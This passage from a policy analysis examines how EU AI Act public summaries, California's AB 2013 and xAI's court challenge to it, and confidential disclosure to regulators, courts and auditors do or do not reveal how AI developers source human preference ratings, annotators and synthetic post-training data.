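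These scores measure how well a provider filled in the template, which is not quite the same as how much it disclosed. Bria AI scored 100% on several sections because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. SmolLM3 got 0% for the usefulness of its section on synthetic and other data, partly because Hugging Face entered models already on the market in the field meant for models that were not. Only 28 of the 242 metrics cover sections 2.5 and 2.6, where commissioned ratings and AI feedback belong, compared with 46 for web scraping. Since the metrics follow the template, a provider loses no marks for leaving out its vendors or what they pay.

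At least one modifier has published a summary. SpeakLeash, the open collaboration behind Bielik, published one for that model, which it describes as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model.

### OpenAI's three summaries

The threat of fines seems to have prompted OpenAI to publish its summaries. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) was three months late. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was on time, dated 2 September, the day before the model's release.

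The three documents use nearly the same wording, and their account of human-made data is identical. Section 1.3 lists "human-generated text" among the ingredients. Section 2.6 has two sentences on who produces such data. The first states that "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve" across many kinds of task, and the second gives the example of "experienced professionals" who produced data "representing real-world knowledge work". Section 2.2.2 adds that third parties gave OpenAI access to "data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which may or may not include human feedback.

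A reader can learn from these two sentences that OpenAI has more than one vendor and that some of the people involved are professionals. The words "preference", "rating" and "feedback" do not appear in any of the three summaries. Someone who knew nothing else about the company could not tell that it had ever trained a model on people's comparisons of two answers, a method it described at length in the InstructGPT paper. The two sentences probably still satisfy section 2.6, which requires only a narrative description.

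OpenAI's answers about user data are confusing. It ticks "No" when asked whether it used data from interactions with "the AI model", but "Yes" for interactions with its other products, which include ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Presumably it takes "the AI model" to mean the new model, which the public could not have used before its release. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used ChatGPT data. After the second answer, OpenAI explains that it may train on people's interactions, subject to their settings and opt-outs, but it doesn't distinguish ratings from conversations.

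The summaries are most informative about synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family as sources for GPT-5.2; GPT-5.4 as a source for GPT-5.5; and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources for GPT-6 Astra. It also mentions, but does not name, "specialized internal and third-party models" that may have generated examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, among other things. The template requires OpenAI to name any third-party model that is a general-purpose model on the EU market, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of the unnamed models meets that description.

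The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of Apertus, shows how much more a provider can disclose. It gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens instead of just ticking a box, and lists 18 large datasets of text, audio and images, with links and licences. But the text datasets it names are for pre-training. For post-training, the institute links to the code that prepared the data for version 1 and promises the equivalent for version 1.5. It ticks "Yes" for synthetic data but names no model. The summary itself has almost nothing on post-training, though a patient reader could follow the links.

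### Anthropic, Google and Mistral

Three other large developers that had published no summary by January have since published one. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Ministral 3 3B, a small model. Mistral's summary is dated 31 July 2025, four months before the model's release, so the year may be an error for 2026.

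| Provider | Human examples and ratings | User data | Models that generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Preference data" appears among the types of content, with no source | Chats and coding sessions, if users allow it or send feedback; employees' use of internal models | Types of model only, plus some unreleased Anthropic models |
| Google | "Human-preference data" in post-training; some data "directly from its workforce" | Data from Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly internal and more specialised models |
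| Mistral AI | "Human-curated datasets" from third parties | User interactions, with an opt-out | Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3, internal models and third parties' synthetic data |

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google confirm that they use preference data, but neither explains where the data come from. Google's "workforce" could mean employees, contractors or both. Anthropic's entry in section 2.6, where commissioned human labels belong, mentions only physical texts that the company acquired. Data from vendors may be included in section 2.2.2, where Anthropic reports private datasets "covering diverse domains and content types". Anthropic says more about human raters elsewhere. Its *Model training notice* lists "feedback and ratings from people" among its methods, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers. A reader would therefore learn less about human feedback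 from the compulsory document than from Anthropic's voluntary ones.

Mistral and OpenAI report the same kind of data in different sections. Mistral lists its human-curated datasets under section 2.2.2 and ticks "No" for 2.6, while OpenAI lists its vendors under 2.6. Anyone who compared only section 2.6 would conclude that OpenAI pays people to create data and Mistral does not.

Mistral's summary is also the best evidence that the law can make companies disclose new information. Mistral AI states on its help pages, "We do not disclose the datasets used to train our models." Its documentation for Mistral Large 3 mentioned synthetic data that the company generated itself. In the public summary, it names two of the models that generated this data and acknowledges that outside suppliers provide both human-curated and synthetic data. These details are modest, but Mistral published them despite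 having a reason to keep them private.

Other answers fall short of what the template requires. Anthropic describes the models behind its synthetic data only as speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, even though providers must name any general-purpose model on the market. Google's list of large public datasets gives only sectors, such as education and law, and names no datasets. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, gave Anthropic's summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

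Providers have most clearly fallen short on websites, where the template is most precise. They must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. The law firm Pinsent Masons also read the template as requiring developers to publish the websites that supplied the most data. The AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named specific sites by August 2026. The Lab accuses most providers of "trying to box-tick their way out" of their obligations. That complaint is fair about websites but less fair about human feedback, where a provider can give a vague answer and still comply with the template.

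### Enforcement and the Parliament's longer list

The number of summaries has grown quickly since enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August. By early December, its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including several from Chinese developers. It also listed 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. Four of these are IBM's and two are Writer's, although the two companies came first and second in the transparency index. A missing summary is therefore not a reliable sign that a company is secretive about its data. The lab may also have missed some summaries, because providers put them in obscure places. OpenAI, for example, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act.

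Euractiv has reported that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply. The office could use its powers to obtain the missing website lists, the names of public datasets above the 3% threshold and the names of models that generated synthetic data. The model names would matter for post-training because they would show more of the distillation and AI feedback between companies. But the office can't penalise a provider for leaving out vendors, wages or instructions, because the template doesn't require them.

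The Commission could change that by revising the template, which it has said it will do if experience shows a need. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions instead of narrative answers, clearer guidance on what each field should contain, and one official website for all summaries. More structure would especially help with human feedback. If section 2.6 had separate boxes for human examples, human ratings and the suppliers of each, OpenAI could not cover them all in two sentences.

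The European Parliament has called for a different change, an itemised list of the copyrighted works that providers use, which would also cover fine-tuning. This would address a weakness in the current rule. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) points out that copyright owners cannot inspect a developer's data, so the public summary is their only routine source of information. Kochetkov finds that the duty to publish it suits regulatory oversight better than the people who would have to act on the information. An author cannot tell from a phrase like "general web content" whether a developer used a particular book.

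A list of works would be less useful for preference data. A contractor's judgment that one answer is better than another is probably not a copyrighted work, and a contractor who writes a full answer will often have signed away the rights to it. The Parliament's list could therefore run to millions of entries without naming any data vendors, though it might include a textbook whose questions a developer had turned into fine-tuning examples.

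## California's training-data law and xAI's trade-secret challenge

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's training-data law, AB 2013, in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California, free or paid, to post documentation about the system's training data on their own website. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) gives the full text, now sections 3110 and 3111 of the state's Civil Code. The law is a few paragraphs long and provides no template for the documentation, which must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve topics. Most of these topics would reveal something about preference data if a developer addressed them for that data separately.

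| Topic | What a full answer could reveal about preference data |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Which vendors supplied it |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Whether the ratings were for safety, style or coding, for example |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Roughly how many comparisons there are |
| 4. Types of data points | The kinds of label that annotators used |
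| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent or public domain | Very little |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether ratings came from a vendor |
| 7. Personal information | Whether users' conversations are included |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Very little |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why | Whether the developer discarded disputed comparisons, for example |
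| 10. Collection period | Whether annotators are still at work |
| 11. Dates of first use | When the ratings entered development |
| 12. Synthetic data generation | Perhaps whether another model gave the ratings |

The fourth topic fits preference data well. For datasets with labels, the statute defines "types of data points" as the types of labels used, and an annotator's judgment that one answer is better than another is a label. The twelfth topic, synthetic data generation, fits less well. The statute defines it as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Using a model to turn a thousand contractor-written questions into a million similar ones clearly meets this definition, but using one only to pick the better of two answers may not, so a developer could arguably leave AI feedback out of its disclosure.

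None of the law's listed topics covers annotators' pay, countries or instructions. The list is open-ended ("including, but not limited to"), so the state could in theory demand more. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that when the law took effect, the Attorney General had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary must be.

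### Fine-tuners have to publish too

California's law counts anyone who substantially modifies an AI system for public use as a "developer", whereas the EU normally exempts companies that modify another company's model unless they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In California, an update is a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". A start-up that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand examples and sells it as a legal assistant would therefore probably have to describe those examples. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, finds no company-size threshold in the law's text and no general exemption for open-weight models.

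This is a better test for post-training data because it depends on how much the system changes, but it is harder to apply because developers adjust their models constantly and the statute doesn't define when a change becomes material. On the most natural reading, a fine-tuner documents only the data it used, so its customers would still need the original developer's summary. PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge has left open whether the law covers systems that a company licenses.

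The law's narrow exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. Its definition of the public also excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own doctors doesn't have to publish anything.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj expects the Attorney General to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general state law against unlawful business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how a court would count violations for a missing summary. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, so it seems to take the duty seriously.

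### What the companies filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. The sources it lists include information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which puts a customer's chat and a contractor's rating in the same category. One sentence covers synthetic data, and it doesn't mention which models produced the data. The summary gives the size only as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video. OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021, but it gives these dates for all the data together, so readers can't determine when a particular set of ratings entered training.

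OpenAI's California filing mentions human trainers but not the vendors who supply them. Its EU summaries mention vendors and name several of the models that generated synthetic data. The European requirement has therefore produced more information about OpenAI's post-training, even though California's list of topics looks more demanding.

Anthropic's filing is longer, and Johnston quotes much of it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. It reports that it still collects data from "data labeling services, opted-in user contributions, and internal generation", among other sources. This confirms that outside companies label data for Anthropic. The section of its EU summary meant for commissioned labels does not mention this.

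Johnston argues that the filing nevertheless falls short of the statute. Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest public model. Neither document gives the dates when the datasets were first used. An AI detector classified the whole filing as AI-generated, and the file's title began with "[DRAFT]". Johnston still thinks it may be the best of the filings.

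xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also published a summary. According to Popular AI, it names broad groups such as public internet data, third-party material and data from users. Google filed by the deadline as well, the law firm Davis+Gilbert reports. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), from another law firm, predicts that smaller developers will copy the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which identifies a specific dataset. If so, the vagueness of the first filings will matter well beyond the companies that wrote them.

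### xAI goes to court

xAI published its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's central argument, that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company, now called SpaceXAI, made three constitutional claims. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

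On 16 January 2026, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. The state replied that xAI had no standing to sue. Judge Jesus Bernal heard arguments on 23 February and ruled on 4 March. He held that xAI had standing because California would not rule out taking action against it. But he refused the injunction because xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

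xAI took the decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom", to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Judge Bernal paused the original case in the meantime. The appeals court heard argument on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force. The appeal is about temporary relief, so the decision may not settle whether the law is constitutional, although the judges' reasoning could affect many other disclosure laws.

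### Is a description of training data property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and whether disclosing the data could be a taking depended on when the company had submitted it. Federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing those could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 it knew the terms on which the agency could disclose its data.

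xAI argues its claim in two ways. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, considers the bolder one, that the law seizes xAI's property outright, and knows of nobody who has ever won such a claim over a trade secret. The more conventional version is that regulation has damaged the property so badly that it amounts to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the regulation, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the secret when investing in it.

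xAI's most helpful precedent is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and planned to publish reports that might help public health. A federal appeals court in Boston held that this would be a taking. But an ordered list of ingredients is close to a recipe, while a statement that Grok learned from web pages, third-party data and users would not help anyone build Grok. Hattingh similarly argues that if xAI has invented a better way to filter training data, it can disclose that it filters the data without revealing how.

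Judge Bernal didn't decide whether xAI's information is valuable, because xAI hadn't described it. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But in its complaint, xAI discussed AI companies in general and conceded that their datasets overlap. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI could plead more specific facts later, perhaps under seal.

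xAI's argument about expectations is somewhat better. The company started in 2023, before California proposed the law, and by 2026 it could not withdraw the models it had already released. Both Hattingh and Sokhansanj think this retroactive reach makes the law more vulnerable. But Hattingh also argues that an AI company in 2023 had no tradition of secrecy to rely on and should have expected some regulation.

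The Ninth Circuit has rejected a related claim by drug companies against an Oregon law on price transparency. According to the companies, the court held that firms in a highly regulated industry can't expect their secrets to stay confidential (Bloomberg Government, *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets*, 2026). That reasoning may not help California much, because few people would have called chatbots a highly regulated industry in 2023. The Supreme Court may still hear the case. In June 2026 it asked for the federal government's opinion (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

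California argues that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. Sokhansanj points out that xAI's claim becomes much weaker if the Attorney General accepts filings like OpenAI's. However, the public would learn very little from such filings. Requiring vendors' names or annotators' instructions would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's claim.

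A legislature that wants more detail about post-training data can reduce this risk by naming the required details in advance and applying the duty only to future models, so that no company could reasonably have expected to keep them secret. It can also let companies withhold trade secrets, as California did in SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, though a company could abuse such an exemption. It could instead require companies to send the sensitive details only to a regulator.

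### Can California make xAI say it?

xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. The result will depend heavily on how strictly the court examines the law, and there are three main possibilities.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have since applied the test to disclosures required for other purposes. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a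 substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants applied, requires a law to closely fit a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.

Judge Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people decide which AI product to use. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, had said that consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In PPC Land's account, the judge thought it strained credulity to argue that no consumer could use the information. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary, and he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim.

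On appeal, xAI argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. California replies that facts that help people choose a product are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and urges the court to apply *Zauderer*. It also notes that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data were secret.

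xAI relies as well on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit in 2024 sided with Elon Musk's social network against a Californian law on content moderation. That law required platforms to report how they dealt with certain controversial kinds of content. The comparison seems weak for a list of data sources, which expresses no opinion about anything. It would be stronger for annotators' instructions, which might explain how to rate answers about abortion or immigration. Even there, the court suggested that a platform's existing policies could be commercial speech, while its opinions about them and its reasons for them were different. A duty to publish instructions that already exist would therefore be safer than a duty to justify them.

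The median wage of data workers is a fact, but Judge Bernal's reasoning depends on consumers wanting the information to choose a product, so a state would have to show that some consumers care what these workers earn. The state should also require only the number. Requiring companies to declare whether the pay was "fair" would invite the kind of objection that defeated part of the US rule on conflict minerals, where the label carried a moral judgement.

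Popular AI reports that during the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It's a good question, since some consumer might want to know almost anything about a product. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises another brief on the state's side, gives a partial answer. The institute wants a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products, but one that would still rule out undue burdens on the speaker.

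### What counts as one data point?

xAI's third claim is that a company can't tell what the law requires, because the statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and the list of topics is open-ended. Judge Bernal was not convinced. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* quotes his remark that the company "seems to understand and use with ease 'dataset' throughout its Complaint". He also held that a list can give fair warning without being complete.

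xAI has a better point about "data point", at least for preference data. A developer with a dataset like NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference could report about 40,000 data points or, if it counted each of the three to five ratings behind every comparison, between about 120,000 and 200,000. For InstructGPT, the choice would be between 33,207 ranked prompts and roughly 200,000 pairs or more. Any of these numbers would be honest, but comparing one company's prompts with another's pairs would be meaningless. A single sentence of guidance could fix this by telling developers to count each judgement by one person about one pair of answers.

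### Which facts about post-training data are secret?

xAI's complaint treats training data more or less as a single secret, but some facts about commissioned ratings are much more valuable to a competitor than others. A fact is a trade secret only if it has value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. Suppose that California asked Larkfield, the imaginary provider from the discussion of the EU template, for six facts about the ratings it bought.

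| Fact | Exact answer | Coarser answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor names | Three names, with each vendor's share of the work | The three names, a year later |
| Countries | 412 annotators in Kenya, 230 in the Philippines and so on | Every country with more than 5% of annotators |
| Pay | The rate for each project | Lowest and median hourly pay in each country |
| Instructions | Every dated version in full | What annotators should put first when aims conflict |
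| Mix of tasks | 31% coding, 22% medicine and so on | An alphabetical list of subjects |
| Number of comparisons | 184,300 | Between 100,000 and 1 million |

A rival that knew Larkfield's vendors could try to hire the same experts, and might guess at an unannounced product if one vendor specialised in radiologists. But the large vendors already work for many developers, and OpenAI has named several of its suppliers in papers. Former workers are a less reliable source of this information because they may never have learned who the buyer was. Delaying disclosure by a year would protect most product plans. Google's concern about data poisoning is a better argument for keeping the names secret.

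The countries where a vendor hires are hardly secret, because it has to tell applicants where the jobs are. A competitor could learn at most which languages Larkfield is working on, and that will be clear from the finished product anyway. Disclosing only a region, such as "Africa" or "Asia", would defeat the purpose because it doesn't tell a reader which labour laws apply.

Annotators know their own hourly wage, and a vendor that recruits in public usually has to advertise one. The price the developer pays the vendor is more sensitive. Knowing it would help a rival negotiate, and anyone who also knew the wage could work out the vendor's margin, so the vendor might have its own trade-secret claim. A rule about working conditions need only require disclosure of the wage. Rivals could still use that to outbid Larkfield for scarce specialists, but they can already do so using a job advertisement.

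The trade-secret objection is strongest for annotators' instructions. These contain what a developer has learned, often through many corrections, about what makes an answer good, and a rival could give them to its own annotators immediately. The instructions may still be secret even if thousands of annotators have read them, provided everyone signed a confidentiality agreement. A summary of the main priorities would reveal much less. OpenAI has disclosed that InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness first during training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents about how their models should behave. But a summary would not be enough for someone investigating a particular fault, because it could easily omit a minor instruction, such as the one that may have made InstructGPT hedge too much.

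The mix of tasks is nearly as sensitive for a company that keeps its methods private. Finding good proportions takes expensive experiments, and competitors can't infer them from job advertisements, which show that someone is hiring chemists but not how much of the training data the chemists wrote. An alphabetical list of subjects would hide the proportions, and a hospital could still use it to check whether Larkfield had paid anyone to compare medical answers.

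A rival could use the total number of comparisons to estimate roughly what Larkfield spent, but not to learn how to spend the same money well. Open developers routinely publish such totals, and AB 2013 already allows ranges. Separate totals for each subject would reveal more, because together they would show the mix of tasks.

Facts that are harmless separately can also be valuable in combination, and American courts recognise trade secrets in compilations of public information. All six exact answers together would nearly amount to a purchasing plan, but the coarser answers would not, except perhaps for a small developer with one vendor and one product.

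AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose which countries annotators worked in or what they earned. Judging by these examples, those facts are among the least sensitive. A law about post-training data could require both without exposing much that developers want to keep secret.

### The work of compiling a list

Collecting the information also takes work, which is the main objection to AB 412, a California bill that Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025. The bill would require developers to document the copyrighted works they used in training and to answer copyright owners who ask about their own works. Opponents argue that small developers could not do this. Copyright exists as soon as someone writes a text or takes a photograph, no register lists every work, and one photograph may appear on hundreds of websites that don't name the photographer.

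Even a very large company may produce an unconvincing list of its training data. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. A federal judge said the likelihood of this being all of them "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Nobody outside the company could have corrected the list from public information, whether Meta could not find the other issues or did not look hard enough.

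Commissioned data are much easier to trace. A developer that buys comparisons has a contract, instructions and an invoice, and the vendor has to know whom to pay. OpenAI could report how unevenly WebGPT's contractors had shared the work because someone had recorded how much each contractor did. Most of the extra work would be asking vendors for information they already have, and future contracts could require that information with each delivery.

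Some post-training data would still be hard to document. A vendor may use subcontractors, an open preference dataset may have passed through several hands, and a user's thumbs up leaves no purchase record. Older projects are also a problem because the law reaches back to 2022, and a vendor may have since closed or deleted its records. A developer could reasonably say that the information no longer exists, as the EU already allows for older models. These difficulties don't excuse a company from describing ratings it bought recently.

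In Congress, as in AB 412, the focus is on copyright. The TRAIN Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners who suspect a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for its training records. This would give developers a strong reason to record what they used. But annotators who want to know which model their ratings trained would usually have no copyright to assert, and so could not obtain a subpoena.

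## Confidential disclosure to regulators, auditors and courts

A developer that refuses to publish its annotators' instructions may still agree to show them to someone who has to keep them secret, such as a government official, an auditor, or an expert for the other side in a lawsuit. Competitors would not see the instructions, which removes most of the trade-secret objection. But everyone else has to trust that the person reviewing the records asked for the right ones and understood them.

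### The AI Act's confidential file

Besides the public summary, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the file must include the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned them, the number of data points, and any methods for detecting bias or unsuitable sources. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning.

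The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns this list into a standard Model Documentation Form that labels each entry by who may see it. Companies that build on the model can see the type of data, the broad categories of source and the general approach to cleaning. Only the authorities can see how the provider obtained and selected the data, including how the data were annotated and which models generated synthetic data.

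Larkfield, the imaginary provider, would have to tell the AI Office more about its ratings than it tells the public. But it could probably still leave out its vendors' names and the annotators' pay, because the form has no separate entry for either.

Article 78 requires officials, and any experts who help them, to protect trade secrets. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it afterwards. A data worker who suspected that Larkfield's file was wrong would normally have no way to read it.

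Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the file unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for Ai2, which publishes its data. But a company qualifies by releasing its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and some basic information under an open licence, which don't reveal who rated the model's answers. For such a company, the public summary may be the only description of its training data that the Act requires.

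### Stricter rules for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, which include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under Article 10, providers of these systems must manage the sourcing and labelling of their training data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Annex IV requires a technical file with datasheets that describe where the data came from and how they were selected and labelled.

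These rules can apply to companies that the general-purpose rules exempt. Suppose a recruitment company fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 comparisons in which recruiters picked the better of two CVs. This takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, so the company doesn't have to publish a summary. But it would have to document where the comparisons came from and how the recruiters made them. If every recruiter worked for the same bank, an inspector could reasonably ask whether the data suited a system for hiring nurses.

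The company has some time to prepare because the EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Enforcement will depend heavily on national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026.

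### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office can already investigate providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can request the technical file and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. It can fine providers for incorrect or misleading answers. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, with help from independent experts if necessary. Under Article 93, it can demand changes or have the model taken off the market.

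These powers go well beyond the standard form, but they still depend on the Act's other requirements. The AI Office could presumably ask for Larkfield's vendor contracts to check its account of where the ratings came from. A request for wage records would be harder to justify, because the Act has no rule about what data workers earn.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety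 practices"), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models.

The requests therefore covered training data at least indirectly, through copyright and the missing summaries. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and nothing public indicates that any question was about annotators, vendors or preference data. Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

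One easy check would be to compare the documents a provider has already written. The law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advises providers to keep their technical file, public summary and information for other companies consistent. If Larkfield's file described commissioned ratings and its summary did not, the AI Office could ask Larkfield to explain the difference.

Yicai reports that the office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. The channel might be valuable for preference data, since an annotator may know that a vendor's account of the data is false even if nobody at the developer does. However, an annotator who knows the buyer only as "the client" may not know which provider to report.

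### Inspection in copyright lawsuits

American courts can require a developer to open its training data to the people suing it. The best-known example is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, brought by book authors. Under a 2024 inspection protocol, OpenAI put the data on a secure computer without an internet connection in its San Francisco office. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and computers outside. They could take notes but could not copy any training data into them.

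Inspection under these conditions is slow, and its results can be lost. In The New York Times's separate case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines for searching its data. The newspaper's lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the results on one machine. OpenAI disputed their account.

Searching the data reliably is also difficult. Shen and colleagues point out that a non-technical inspector might search only for exact strings of words, which would miss a paraphrase or a translation. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can complete a passage word for word even when their training data did not contain it. An inspector who sees such a completion could wrongly conclude that the passage was in the data.

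Court inspection can still have large consequences. In another authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Annotators usually have no copyright to assert, so they would need a different claim, perhaps under employment law, to obtain a vendor's payroll records. Courts also act only when somebody sues, and people who don't know where a developer's data came from may not know they have grounds to sue.

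### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors can see a company's records without a lawsuit. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment comes from a voluntary accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. The accord doesn't give the public a right to see the records.

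Anthropic had already begun offering evaluators deep access to its information as an alternative to publishing it, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists "compute or training information" as commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic", 2026) reports that six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, have access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

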